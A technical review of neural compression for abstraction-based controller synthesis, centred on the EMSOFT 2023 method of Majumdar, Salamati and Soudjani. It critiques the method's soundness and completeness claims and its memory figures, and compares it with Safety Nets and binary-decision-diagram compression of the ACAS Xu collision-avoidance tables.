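# Neural networks in abstraction-based controller synthesis: the EMSOFT 2023 method and Mirco Giacobbe's neural abstractions

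## Who did the work, and the memory problem it addresses

Abstraction-based controller synthesis computes controllers with a mathematical guarantee. A controller is a rule that chooses an input for a system, such as the speed and turn rate of a car, from the system's current state. The method replaces the continuous system with a finite model, solves the control task on that model by exhaustive computation, and translates the solution back to the real system. This takes a great deal of memory. In *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, presented at the embedded software conference EMSOFT 2023, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani proposed replacing the method's largest tables with small neural networks and correcting the networks' errors.

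Rupak Majumdar and Mahmoud Salamati of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Kaiserslautern wrote the EMSOFT 2023 paper with Sadegh Soudjani of Newcastle University. Mirco Giacobbe, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, is not an author, and none of the 40 references in the preprint are to his work.

Both lines of work use the words "neural abstraction", but in different senses. In the EMSOFT title, "neural" describes the whole of "abstraction-based controller synthesis", meaning that the synthesis is done with the help of neural networks. The finite model is of the usual kind, and the networks replace its tables. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe had already made "neural abstraction" a technical term in *Neural Abstractions*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. Their neural abstraction is a network that approximates a system's dynamics, with a proved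 bound on the error, and they used it to check the safety of systems that have no control inputs. Giacobbe includes that paper in his selected publications, but not the EMSOFT one. The two groups do have personal ties, since Edwards (2024) thanks Soudjani as a collaborator and Majumdar as an examiner in his Oxford thesis, *Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis*.

### From a continuous system to a finite game

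The simplest benchmark in the EMSOFT paper is a car on a square of side 5. Its state is its position, its input is a velocity, and a disturbance can push each component of the velocity off by up to 0.025 in either direction. Systems of this sort obey

$$\dot{x}(t) \in f(x(t),u(t)) + W,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the input, $f$ the law of motion (nonlinear, in most cases of interest) and $W$ a box of possible disturbances. The sign $\in$ stands where one would expect an equals sign because the law allows a whole set of velocities at each moment. $W$ carries no probabilities. The guarantee has to hold against the worst disturbance in the box.

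Two simplifications make the problem finite. The controller measures the state only at regular intervals, every 0.4 units of time for this car, and holds its input constant in between. A grid divides the state space into cells, here 0.05 wide, and limits the inputs to a finite set. For the car, this gives 810,000 cell-input pairs.

The finite abstraction consists of the cells, the inputs and a transition relation, which is a table that lists, for each cell and input, every cell the system might occupy at the next sample. There are usually several such cells. Suppose the car starts anywhere in one cell and drives with a fixed input $u$ for 0.4 time units. The motion shifts the cell by $0.4u$, and the disturbance adds up to $0.4 \times 0.025 = 0.01$ on every side. The car ends up in a square of side 0.07, which overlaps two or three cells along each axis, so between four and nine in all. The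 table lists all of them, so the abstraction is sound, meaning it leaves out no behaviour of the original system. It also includes behaviour the car cannot have, because the next step starts from the whole of each listed cell, including corners the car could not have reached.

The task in the EMSOFT paper is a reach-avoid specification: reach a target set without entering an unsafe set first. On the grid this becomes a game. The controller picks an input, and an opponent, who stands for the disturbance and for the uncertainty about where in the cell the system is, picks one of the listed successors. The standard solution works backwards. It begins with a set $P$ of cells that lie wholly inside the target, and it rules out any cell that so much as touches the unsafe set. Then it adds the cells from which the controller can force a move into $P$:

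$$\mathrm{Pre}(P) = \{\bar{x} \mid \text{some input } \bar{u} \text{ has } T(\bar{x},\bar{u}) \subseteq P\},$$

where $T(\bar{x},\bar{u})$ is the set of successors in the table. An input with nine possible successors, eight of them in $P$, does not count. The algorithm records each input that qualifies and repeats the step until no new cell joins. The final $P$ is the winning set, the states from which some controller is sure to meet the specification, and the recorded pairs of cell and input are the controller. Richer requirements, such as returning to a region for ever, follow the same recipe with more bookkeeping. In *NL2RCtrl* (2026), for instance, the winning set consists of pairs: a grid state together with the state of a small automaton that tracks progress on the specification.

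To control the real car, the device measures the state at each sample, finds the cell that contains it, looks up an input and applies it until the next sample. *CSymPlan* (2026), a planning method for robot arms, gives two conditions under which the guarantee holds for the real system. Every input the controller may choose on the grid must be available to the real system, and the cell containing the real next state must always be among the successors in the table. The sequence of cells the real trajectory visits is then one of the plays the controller is already known to win. Specialists call this link between the real system and the grid a feedback refinement relation. Reissig, Weber and Rungger, who introduced it, proved in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) that it is both necessary and sufficient for transferring controllers in this way.

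The guarantee holds in only one direction. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that, with a sound abstraction, failure to find a controller on the grid does not show that the real system has none. A coarse grid may have given the opponent too many moves. A grid with a single cell permits every trajectory, so nothing useful follows from it. The remedy is a finer grid, which requires more memory and computation.

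### Why the tables outgrow memory

With 50 grid points on each axis, a system with two state dimensions has $50^2 = 2{,}500$ states. A car model that also tracks heading, speed and turn rate has five dimensions and $50^5 = 312.5$ million states. The transition relation grows even faster because it has a row for every pair of state and input, and the rows get longer as dimensions are added. The count below assumes 100 inputs, successors that fill a box three cells wide along each axis, and four bytes for each transition.

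| | Two dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| States | 2,500 | 312.5 million |
| State-input pairs | 250,000 | 31.25 billion |
| Successors per pair | 9 | 243 |
| Transitions | 2.25 million | about 7.6 trillion |
| Storage | 9 megabytes | about 30 terabytes |

Some of this growth is probably unavoidable. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, treat an abstraction as a lossy code for a system's trajectories and derive a lower bound on the size it needs for a given accuracy. They start from a coding theorem in which the smallest achievable mean squared error shrinks only as $N^{-2/n}$, where $N$ is the number of code words and $n$ is the dimension. At that limit, halving the typical error takes $2^n$ times as many code words, which is four times as many in two dimensions and 32 times as many in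 five. Their result concerns average accuracy in systems without inputs, so it does not settle how large an abstraction controller synthesis needs, but it suggests that a better grid is unlikely to remove the problem.

Macoveiciuc (2024) writes in *Computational Efficiency in Symbolic Optimal Control* that standard algorithms have failed on problems with more than two state dimensions mainly because they ran out of memory, as processors have become fast enough that computing time is less of a limit.

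Memory runs out in two places. One is synthesis, where the backward search repeatedly consults the transition relation, so the relation has to stay in working memory. For the five-dimensional car in the EMSOFT benchmarks, it takes up 364 gigabytes, and the machine had 100. A hard disk could hold that much, but Majumdar and colleagues consider synthesis from disk unworkable because the search reads the relation in an unpredictable order.

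After synthesis, the transition relation can be discarded, leaving only the controller, a table that lists one or more permitted inputs for each winning state. This table is much smaller than the transition relation, but it has to fit on the chip inside the device. Even toy examples can produce controller tables of several megabytes, which is too much for many microcontrollers. The table for the five-dimensional car, on a finer grid than the one used for synthesis, took up 47 gigabytes. A program that avoids storing the transition relation may still produce a full-size controller table.

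### How earlier tools saved memory, and where they fall short

One long-standing remedy is the binary decision diagram, a graph that encodes a yes-or-no table compactly by merging the parts that repeat. It works well for systems of low dimension, but in higher dimensions the diagrams also become very large, and operations on them are slow. Majumdar and colleagues note that SCOTS, a widely used synthesis tool, moved away from them in its second version because of the running time. Other researchers applied similar diagrams to the finished controller, keeping only one permitted input per state and choosing it to make the diagram small. This saves space, but the device still has to evaluate the diagram each time it needs an input.

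A different family of tools stores no transition relation at all, or only parts of it, and computes transitions when the search asks for them. This is possible because a formula can stand in for a row of the table. The program simulates the undisturbed system once, from the centre of a cell, and then applies a growth bound, which limits how far any other trajectory from that cell can stray:

$$\beta(r) = e^{L\tau} r + \int_0^{\tau} e^{Ls}\, w \, ds.$$

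Here $r$ is half the width of the cell, $\tau$ the sampling time, $w$ the largest disturbance, and $L$ a matrix that bounds how strongly the law of motion drives neighbouring states apart. For the two-dimensional car, $L$ is zero, so the bound is $0.025 + 0.4 \times 0.025 = 0.035$ on each side of the centre. This gives the same square of side 0.07 without a table.

MPI-SWS lists Majumdar as a collaborator on "lazy" synthesis, which computes transitions only for the regions the search has to explore. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (2018) combines this idea with several grids of different fineness, so that the algorithm uses a fine grid only where a coarse one fails. The savings can be large, but they depend on the problem. Macoveiciuc objects that most such methods are heuristics with no guaranteed savings, and that the multi-grid versions can use more memory than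 the plain method when a heavy disturbance or a cluttered environment forces them onto the finest grid. His own algorithms come with a proof that they remove one source of exponential memory use. Abate (2025) writes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that current algorithms either produce small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly.

The main objection in the EMSOFT paper is that computing a row on demand requires equations for the system, or at least a compact formula for its growth bound, and often neither is available. Samari and colleagues describe models of real systems as frequently unavailable, too simplified or too complex to be of use, which is why a growing body of work builds the finite abstraction from recorded trajectories instead. The guarantee then holds with a stated level of confidence, since no finite set of recordings covers everything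 a system can do. An abstraction learned this way is a table with no formula for recomputing discarded rows, so the program has to keep the table in some form and can save memory only by making that form smaller.

This argument is good for systems known only through data, but much weaker elsewhere. Majumdar and colleagues concede that when the equations are known, on-the-fly methods may do better than theirs if solving the equations takes less time than evaluating the network. Their method starts with the huge table and keeps it on disk, where training can read it in a predictable order. It puts only a neural representation of the table, with the network's errors corrected, into working memory.

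## What is proved: replacing the tables without losing the guarantee

A neural network trained on a table will get some entries wrong, and a single wrong entry can void a controller's guarantee. If the network leaves out a cell the car can reach, the synthesis may approve an input that leads into an obstacle. Majumdar and colleagues therefore train their networks on the whole transition relation rather than a sample of it. After training, they run each network on every row and compare the output with the correct entry, so they know the size of every error before they use the network.

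The table holds the right answer for every pair of cell and input, so a network trained on it, unlike most neural networks, never has to handle a case missing from its training data. Overfitting therefore does no harm, and a larger network fits the table better. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, also relied on having a finite set of inputs to check the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid, so they could check the network by running it on each grid point. This works for any architecture, but only if the number of points is manageable. A network that has to be right everywhere in a continuous region needs a different kind of proof, because the region has infinitely many points.

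### Boxes with a safety margin

The simpler version of the method uses regression, which means the network predicts numbers. It represents the successors in each row by the smallest box that contains them. A box has a centre $c$ and a radius $r$, the distance from the centre to the edge along each axis. The network takes a cell and an input and estimates the centre as $N^c$ and the radius as $N^r$. For the two-dimensional car, it has hidden layers of 20, 40 and 30 units and about 2,300 adjustable numbers. A second network does the same for the reversed table, which lists the cells the system could have come from.

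Training makes the average error small but does not remove it. The program then goes through the table once more and records the worst error in the centre and the worst error in the radius, separately for each axis:

$$e^c = \max |c - N^c|, \qquad e^r = \max |r - N^r|.$$

The corrected neural representation keeps the predicted centre and adds both errors to the predicted radius:

$$R^c = N^c, \qquad R^r = N^r + e^c + e^r.$$

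According to Lemma 3.1 of the EMSOFT paper, every transition in the original table is also in the corrected one. This is because the true upper edge of a box, $c + r$, cannot lie beyond the corrected edge, since $c$ is at most $N^c + e^c$ and $r$ is at most $N^r + e^r$. The same holds for the lower edge with the signs reversed.

For example, a row in one dimension might have a true box with centre 1.00 and radius 0.25, which runs from 0.75 to 1.25. If the network returns a centre of 1.03 and a radius of 0.22, its box runs from 0.81 to 1.25 and leaves out everything between 0.75 and 0.81. If the worst errors over the whole table are 0.05 for the centre and 0.04 for the radius, the corrected radius is $0.22 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.31$. The corrected box runs from 0.72 to 1.34 and contains the true one.

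The margin is the same for every row, so one badly predicted row enlarges all the boxes. It can also be larger than necessary, because the worst centre error and the worst radius error may come from different rows. The largest sum of the two errors within any single row would be enough.

Rounding to cells enlarges the boxes again, because the algorithm counts every cell that the corrected box touches as a successor. The true box ends exactly on cell boundaries, so even a tiny margin adds another layer of cells. With cells 0.05 wide, the interval from 0.72 to 1.34 becomes 0.70 to 1.35, or thirteen cells where the original row had ten. Counting only the cells wholly inside the corrected box would give eleven, and would also be sound because the true box consists of whole cells.

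### Storing the mistakes instead

The second version of the method avoids a common margin by treating prediction as classification, a choice among listed options. For each axis, the network scores every grid position twice, once as the lower corner of the box and once as the upper corner, and the program takes the highest-scoring position for each corner. For the two-dimensional car, with 100 positions per axis, the network has 400 outputs, compared with four for the regression network.

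The program again checks every row. If the predicted box leaves out any true successor, the program stores the correct row in an exception table, a look-up table that overrides the network for the rows it contains. A bad prediction therefore now affects only its own row. If the box is too large but leaves nothing out, the program accepts it, because extra successors do not endanger the guarantee.

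Classification uses more memory than regression because its output layer grows with the grid, and its exception table saves space only if the network is nearly always right. But its boxes fit much better. Majumdar and colleagues measure the fit by the mismatch rate, the number of extra transitions divided by the number in the original table. Over their benchmarks, the forward mismatch rate averaged 0.59 for regression and 0.03 for classification.

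Each representation covers the whole grid and does not depend on the target or the obstacles, so an engineer can reuse the networks to build controllers for new tasks on the same system without retraining them.

### How the search uses the two networks

The search for a controller follows the backward recipe for reach-avoid games, but it obtains the successors from the networks. Starting from the target cells, it repeats three steps:

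1. For each cell won in the last round and each input, the backward network gives a box of cells the system might have come from. Together these boxes form a pool of candidates.
2. For each candidate and each input, the forward network gives a corrected box of successors. The candidate passes if, for at least one input, all the cells of that box are already won. The program discards candidates that touch an obstacle.
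3. The cells that pass join the winning set, and the program records every input with which they passed.

The search ends when a round adds no new cells. Each recorded input leads only to cells added in earlier rounds, so the system comes at least one round closer to the target at every step, whatever the disturbance. For example, the system reaches the target in at most seven steps from a cell added in round seven.

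The pool uses only the cells from the last round, which saves much work. Lemma 3.2 is meant to show that this misses nothing. A cell that becomes winnable in the current round must have at least one successor among the cells from the last round, because if all its successors had become winnable earlier, it would have too.

The safety guarantee depends only on the forward network's correction, because no cell enters the winning set without passing the forward test. An uncorrected backward network could at worst leave good candidates out of the pool.

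### Sound, but not complete

Adding transitions to a table gives the opponent in the game more moves. A controller that wins against the stronger opponent also wins against the weaker one, so it still works on the original grid. The original argument that a controller for the grid also works on the real system still applies. In *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, Reissig, Weber and Rungger prove that if a grid correctly represents a system, and a second model correctly represents the grid, then the second model correctly represents the system.

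The other condition for such a link is that every input the model allows must also be available in the original. Suppose a row of the table is empty because the input drives the car off the grid. A regression network would return a box for that row anyway, so the input would appear usable. The EMSOFT definitions assign a box to every pair of cell and input, so they implicitly assume that no row is empty.

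The extra moves can also make the search miss winnable cells. In the worked example, suppose the cells already won cover the interval from 0.70 to 1.30. The true successors, from 0.75 to 1.25, all lie inside it, so the candidate is winnable on the original table. The corrected box reaches 1.34, so the candidate fails. The result is still sound, because every cell the search returns is winnable, but it may be incomplete. Samari and colleagues reserve the word "complete" for abstractions on which a controller succeeds if and only if it succeeds on the original system. An ordinary grid already falls short of that, and the corrected boxes can lose more winnable cells.

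Lemma 3.3 in the EMSOFT paper is worded more strongly than this. It equates the cells that pass the forward test with "the set of states added to the winning set", and the proof argues for equality in both directions. In one direction, Majumdar and colleagues infer that if a cell fails the test, some of its true successors lie outside the winning set. This does not follow, because the proof treats the corrected box as the true set of successors. As the example shows, that box can extend outside the winning set even when all the true successors are inside. If the lemma only describes what the algorithm adds, it is correct but does not address completeness. Their closing discussion accurately calls the method an under-approximation of the predecessor operator $\mathrm{Pre}$, meaning that each round may miss cells that belong in the result but never includes cells that don't.

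The same gap affects Lemma 3.2. Suppose that in the next round the search adds the cell from 1.30 to 1.35 to the winning set. The candidate from the example would now pass, since its corrected box lies inside that set. But the pool contains only cells that the backward network links to newly added ones, and in the original table this candidate does not lead to the new cell. Unless the backward network's margin includes the candidate, or another input brings it back into the pool, the search never tests it again. The proof assumes that a cell whose successors were all added earlier is already in the winning set, which is true only if the forward test is exact. Keeping failed candidates and testing them again would close this gap, but would take some extra memory and time.

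None of this makes a controller unsafe, but when the search finds no controller, the cause may be the networks' margins, the grid, or both. If the margins are the cause, the remedy is a more accurate network or the classification version.

Majumdar and colleagues point out that the under-approximation also works for richer specifications, such as staying in a safe region forever, as long as these specifications are solved using predecessors and successors.

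### Fitting the controller on the device

Adding a successor to an entry in the transition table only makes the synthesis more cautious. The finished controller is also a table, but its entries cannot be enlarged safely, because an extra input may drive the car into an obstacle.

The valid inputs also do not always form a box. In an example from the paper, a system with one state dimension is at position 0, and the valid inputs are −3, −2, 2 and 3. This is like a car that may pass an obstacle on the left or right but may not drive straight on. Any interval that contains all four inputs also contains 0, which is invalid. A regression network trained on the four values would have the same problem, since the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is their average, 0.

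Majumdar and colleagues therefore train the controller network as a classifier with several correct labels. It has one output for each available input, and the device applies the input with the highest score. The training data mark all the valid inputs of a cell as correct, so the network can learn to choose any of them. This helps because functions that change gradually are easier for a network to represent. If left and right are both valid in one cell but only left is valid in its neighbour, the network can learn to choose left in both. Majumdar and colleagues describe the alternative, choosing one input per cell beforehand so that neighbours agree, as slow and ineffective in practice.

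After training, the program runs the network on every winning cell. If the network's top-scoring input for a cell is not valid, the program stores the cell and its valid inputs in an exception table. The deployed controller checks this table first and uses the network for cells that are not in it.

By Lemma 4.1, this controller has the same winning set as the original, so deployment, unlike synthesis, doesn't shrink the winning set. At every winning cell, it applies an input that the original allowed, so each of its trajectories is one the original could have produced and therefore meets the specification. The deployment step also works with a controller from any abstraction-based tool, so an engineer with enough memory could run an exact synthesis and use a network only for the controller on the device.

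The network no longer shows which cells are losing. A losing cell has no entry in the original table, but the network returns an input for every cell, including those with no guarantee. Someone has to check separately that the system starts inside the winning set. If it does, the controller is guaranteed to keep it there until it reaches the target.

ACAS Xu shows why the exceptions matter. Its designers replaced a large rule table with networks about a thousandth of the size. Bak and Tran analysed the networks without any exception table and found near mid-air collisions, usually in under a minute of computing. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. They did not run the same test on the original table, so the compression may not have caused the near collisions, but nothing in the design ensured that the networks would match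 the table.

Repairing the network's errors can use up the memory it saves. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) puts the networks for one ACAS Xu table at roughly half a megabyte, and argues that the "safety net" needed for correctness largely cancels their advantage over decision diagrams, which reproduce the table exactly. The comparison leaves out the size of the safety net, so it does not establish this. The method of Majumdar and colleagues is open to the same problem, because Lemma 4.1 does not limit the size of the exception table. In their benchmarks, the network was wrong on at most 3.6 per cent of winning cells.

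### What the guarantee takes for granted

All the lemmas compare a network with a table, so if the table omits something the real system can do, the networks will reproduce the omission. In the EMSOFT experiments, the tables came from a sampling method that Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues developed for systems without known equations in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022). They record a finite number of trajectories, fit a growth bound to them with a safety margin, and calculate how many trajectories they need for the bound to hold over the whole state space with a chosen confidence $1-\beta$. If the whole procedure were repeated many times, at most a fraction $\beta$ of the runs would produce a wrong table.

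The margin depends on how fast neighbouring trajectories can separate, and Kazemi and colleagues estimate that rate from data too, so the stated confidence depends on an estimate. An engineer with reliable equations can avoid this weakness by building the table from them instead.

The guarantee also applies only at the sampling times, when the controller measures the state. Between two measurements the two-dimensional car can cross more than seven cells, so it could pass through a thin obstacle without being inside it at a sampling time. Reissig, Weber and Rungger describe a standard remedy of tightening the specification, for instance by enlarging the obstacles, until safety at the sampling times implies safety between them.

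Finally, the device has to compute exactly what the program checked. The program checked the network only at the centres of the cells, so the device must round each measurement to the nearest centre before running the network. Given the raw measurement, the network could return a control input that was never checked. Rounding also rules out most adversarial examples, which are small changes to a network's input that make it fail, because the network receives only inputs that were checked.

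The deployed network must also use the same arithmetic as the network that was checked. Engineers often convert a network to low-precision integers before putting it on a small chip, and this can change which output has the highest score. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), showed that a property of the original network may fail after conversion, and that higher precision is not always safer. Their example is a small network that resists attack with one or three fractional bits but not with two.

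Ordinary floating-point rounding can cause the same problem, though less often. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested certificates that were correct for exact arithmetic. For normally trained image classifiers, he found no certified test image that rounding made unsafe at the usual tolerances. After he altered the weights of a digit classifier to amplify rounding errors, at least 24 of 9,549 certificates were false.

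For a finite table, the engineer can solve this problem by rerunning the check on the converted network, with the same arithmetic as the chip, and building the exception table from the errors that appear.

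## What was measured: memory saved, and what the figures leave out

Majumdar and colleagues tested their method on six simulated systems: cars with two to five state dimensions, an inverted pendulum, and TORA, a standard test problem in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring. They used a cluster with 32 processor cores and 100 GB of RAM. The target for the cars was a square of side 1.6, and the paper lists no obstacles for these runs. Only the two-dimensional car had a disturbance.

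For the five-dimensional car, two regression networks totaling 488 kB replaced a 364 GB transition relation covering 30.7 million state-input pairs. Compression took about 50 hours and the search for a controller took another five. With classification, the networks took up 33 MB and compression took 57 hours. The search took under four hours, probably because tighter boxes left fewer false candidates to test.

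The table below shows the original sizes and the factors by which the networks reduced them. The controllers come from larger or finer grids than the synthesis runs, so the two halves of each row come from different experiments.

| | Transition relation | Saving, regression | Saving, classification | Controller table | Saving, controller network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D car | 78 MB | 159 | 5.8 | 275 MB | 227 |
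| 3D car | 135 MB | 277 | 7.1 | 465 MB | 443 |
| 4D car | 5.6 GB | 11,400 | 235 | 2.2 GB | 1,660 |
| 5D car | 364 GB | 746,000 | 11,100 | 47 GB | 31,800 |
| Pendulum | 23 MB | 47 | 1.1 | 78 MB | 88 |
| TORA | 15.7 GB | 32,200 | 660 | 7.7 GB | 8,580 |
| Average | | 131,000 | 2,010 | | 7,130 |
| Median | | 5,900 | 120 | | 1,050 |

The paper's own averages mostly reflect one system, the five-dimensional car, which accounts for 94 per cent of the regression average, 92 per cent of the classification average and 74 per cent of the deployment average. The medians give a better idea of a typical case. Classification saves almost no memory on the pendulum.

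The regression networks take up 488 kB for every system, and Majumdar and colleagues treat this as evidence that the networks' memory use does not grow with dimension. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, the two networks for the five-dimensional car have about 5,100 parameters between them, which is 20 kB at four bytes each. The rest is presumably file overhead, which may explain why the size is constant. If so, the networks could be much smaller than reported.

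### A more compact table to compare with

The savings also depend on how the original table stores its rows, and this one stores them wastefully. Its 364 GB come to about 12 kB for each state-input pair, but the method needs only one box of successors per pair. Two opposite corners are enough to define a five-dimensional box. They take ten whole numbers, each of which fits in one byte because no axis has more than about a hundred positions. A plain array of corners would therefore hold the whole transition relation in 307 MB, or 615 MB with the reversed table included.

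That would fit in the memory of an ordinary laptop. The EMSOFT search needs only boxes, so it could run on the array directly, with no training and no extra transitions. Compared with this baseline, regression still reduces memory by a factor of about 1,260 for the five-dimensional car, but only 13 for the two-dimensional one. For the pendulum, the two arrays take 139 kB, less than the networks take. The classification networks are smaller than the arrays only for the four- and five-dimensional cars.

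The array grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It grows almost eightfold from the four- to the five-dimensional car, and at that rate it would exceed the cluster's 100 GB at eight dimensions. But compression time grew nearly sevenfold between the same two cars, so at eight dimensions compression would take well over a year on the same hardware. Majumdar and colleagues note that every step can run in parallel on a larger machine. Even so, their experiments do not include a case where the networks are clearly necessary and can clearly be trained in a practical amount of time.

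### What the extra transitions cost

The six forward mismatch rates for regression in the paper's table average 0.572, slightly below the 0.59 that Majumdar and colleagues report. Classification is nearly exact for the larger cars and exact for the pendulum. Its mismatch rate averages 0.03, mostly because of TORA, where the rate is 0.155.

The regression rate may be needlessly high. According to the paper's table of errors, the forward network's worst combined error on any axis is less than half a cell in every benchmark. For the two-dimensional car it is 0.016, and half a cell is 0.025. Since the true box ends on cell boundaries, rounding each predicted edge to the nearest boundary would recover the box exactly, without any safety margin. This works only if the errors are in the same units as the state. The paper's definitions imply that they are, but networks are often trained on rescaled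 data, so someone would need to check the code.

The mismatch rate also only indirectly measures how many winning states the method loses, which is what matters to an engineer. Extra successors can disqualify an input only when they fall outside the winning set, and one can be enough. The paper does not report the sizes of the winning sets, with or without the networks, or how long the standard method takes. Five of the six transition relations fitted in the cluster's memory, so an exact search on those systems would have allowed a comparison of the winning sets and shown the standard method's running time.

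### The size of the exception tables

The memory figures for the classification method and for the compressed controllers count only the networks. Both also need exception tables. The paper does not give their sizes, but it does give the share of entries the networks get wrong, which is enough to roughly estimate the tables' sizes.

For the four-dimensional car, the controller network chooses an invalid input in 3.63 per cent of winning states. The method stores all the valid inputs for each of these states. If these states are typical of the whole controller, their inputs take up 3.63 per cent of its 2.24 GB, or about 81 MB, while the network takes up 1.35 MB. The same calculation gives 212 MB for the five-dimensional car, whose network takes up 1.48 MB. Including these stored inputs lowers the average factor by which the method reduces deployment memory from 7,130 to about 470, and the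 median from 1,050 to about 220.

These estimates are probably too high, because a network is more likely to make errors in states where few inputs are valid, and those states take less space to store. The paper links to its code, which could be run to get a count instead of an estimate.

Keeping only one valid input for each exceptional state would preserve the guarantee and save most of this space. The exceptions would then need at most 0.8 MB on the grid listed for the four-dimensional car. But the original controller could be shrunk in the same way. An array with one two-byte input for each of the grid's roughly 900,000 cells would take 1.8 MB, about as much as the network and its exceptions together. For the five-dimensional car, such an array would need about 570 MB, compared with at most 40 MB for the network and its exceptions.

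In synthesis, the worst case is TORA, where the networks misclassify about 13 per cent of rows in each direction. These rows would take roughly 4 GB if stored as lists of transitions, as the paper defines them, and the memory saving would drop from a factor of 660 to about 4. They would take about 4 MB if stored as boxes. For the pendulum, the networks and listed exceptions together would take slightly more memory than the original table.

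### Simulated systems and sampled tables

Majumdar and colleagues did not run the controllers on an embedded chip. They report the controllers' sizes, but not how long a small processor takes to search the exception table and evaluate the network, or whether it can do both within one sampling period. The controller network has seven hidden layers, so a cheap microcontroller might not be fast enough.

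All six transition relations came from sampled trajectories, and the paper does not state the confidence level for these runs. Salamati's doctoral thesis, *Formal Controller Synthesis for Dynamical Systems* (2024), which includes the EMSOFT work, describes the guarantees of data-driven synthesis as probabilistic. The main reason to use the neural method is to handle systems without known equations, but the paper gives equations for all six benchmarks.

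### Safety Nets for aircraft

The closest evidence from an application comes from aircraft collision avoidance. In August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study of "Safety Nets", which pair a neural network with an exception table, much like the EMSOFT controller. They counted the memory used by both the network and the table.

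Christensen and colleagues worked with two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu: HCAS, which advises a pilot to turn left or right, and VCAS, which advises a pilot to climb or descend. The original tables give a score for every advisory in every situation. The researchers trained their networks to pick only the advisory with the best score, using 40 small networks for HCAS and nine for VCAS. As in the EMSOFT method, they filled the exception table by checking every grid point.

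They also found that networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units each worked best, and that deeper networks made more errors. This may not hold for other tables, since greater depth always reduced the error in the EMSOFT experiments on the three-dimensional car.

The table below gives the final sizes in mebibytes (MiB, about 1.05 million bytes). The last row, which is not from the study, gives the size of a plain array that uses one byte per grid point to store the correct advisory.

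| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct without the exception table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Exception table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Both together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain array of advisories | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB (4,096 MiB) that a table-based version of ACAS X needs, and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But that table covers far more situations than HCAS or VCAS does. HCAS, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft at a single value. Christensen and colleagues warn that a Safety Net for the full system would be considerably larger. On the HCAS and VCAS grids, each Safety Net is larger than the plain array.

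An exception takes more space than an entry in a complete array because it has to record where it applies. An array entry's position identifies its state, so the entry can be a single byte. An entry in the VCAS exception table takes about 280 bytes, so an error rate of 2.2 per cent adds about six bytes for every point on the grid. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a format with 17 bytes per entry would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, slightly less than the array.

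On a workstation with an ordinary processor, each advisory took 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, which is fast enough because the system needs only one per second. Christensen and colleagues did not test on avionics hardware.

The Safety Net's guarantee covers only grid points. In flight, the program rounds the aircraft's state to the nearest grid point, and the advisory is guaranteed to match the table's entry for that point. In abstraction-based control, matching the table at grid points is enough, because the original proof covers every state in the cell. The collision-avoidance tables have no such proof. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original software interpolates between neighbouring grid points, so the Safety Net may give different advice between grid points even though it makes no errors on the grid.

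Damour and colleagues built an earlier Safety Net in 2021 that covered whole regions. According to Christensen and colleagues, the designers divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used verification software to check that every advisory the network could give anywhere in each box was consistent with the table. Boxes that failed went into the exception table. In one of the best configurations, the networks took up about 122 MB and the exceptions only 162 kB, almost the reverse of the VCAS result. This check gives a stronger guarantee, but Damour and colleagues ran it only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time variable.

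### Exact compression with decision diagrams

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, from April 2026, describes a way to compress such tables without introducing errors that need repair. The method reduces five ACAS Xu tables, each 944 MB with nearly 90 million states in six dimensions, to diagrams of 1.8 to 2.8 MB.

Part of this saving comes from leaving out the scores. An array of one-byte advisories would still need about 90 MB per table, 32 to 50 times as much as the diagrams. The diagrams are this small because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. The researchers numbered the grid positions so that neighbours differ in only one bit, which lets the diagram merge more of its parts. They also let the software choose the order in which the diagram tests the bits. For one table, this reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

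Unlike the EMSOFT controllers, these diagrams have run on embedded hardware. On four small computer boards, an average look-up took three to seven microseconds, while the neural networks took 72 to 514. The slowest single look-up, on the weakest board, took 5.8 milliseconds. On a chip with configurable circuits, no look-up took longer than 2.2 microseconds, but the diagram used more than 70 per cent of the chip's main block of memory.

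The researchers also checked five of the older ACAS Xu networks against the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where no manoeuvre was necessary, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states that required one. A network can therefore have a high average agreement and still make frequent errors in the most dangerous situations. The researchers did not build a network with an exception table to correct these errors. They quote a total size of at least 65 MB from an earlier study that held one input fixed, so the size comparison with diagrams is only approximate.

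When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each of them, but the diagrams no longer contain those scores. Adding them would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

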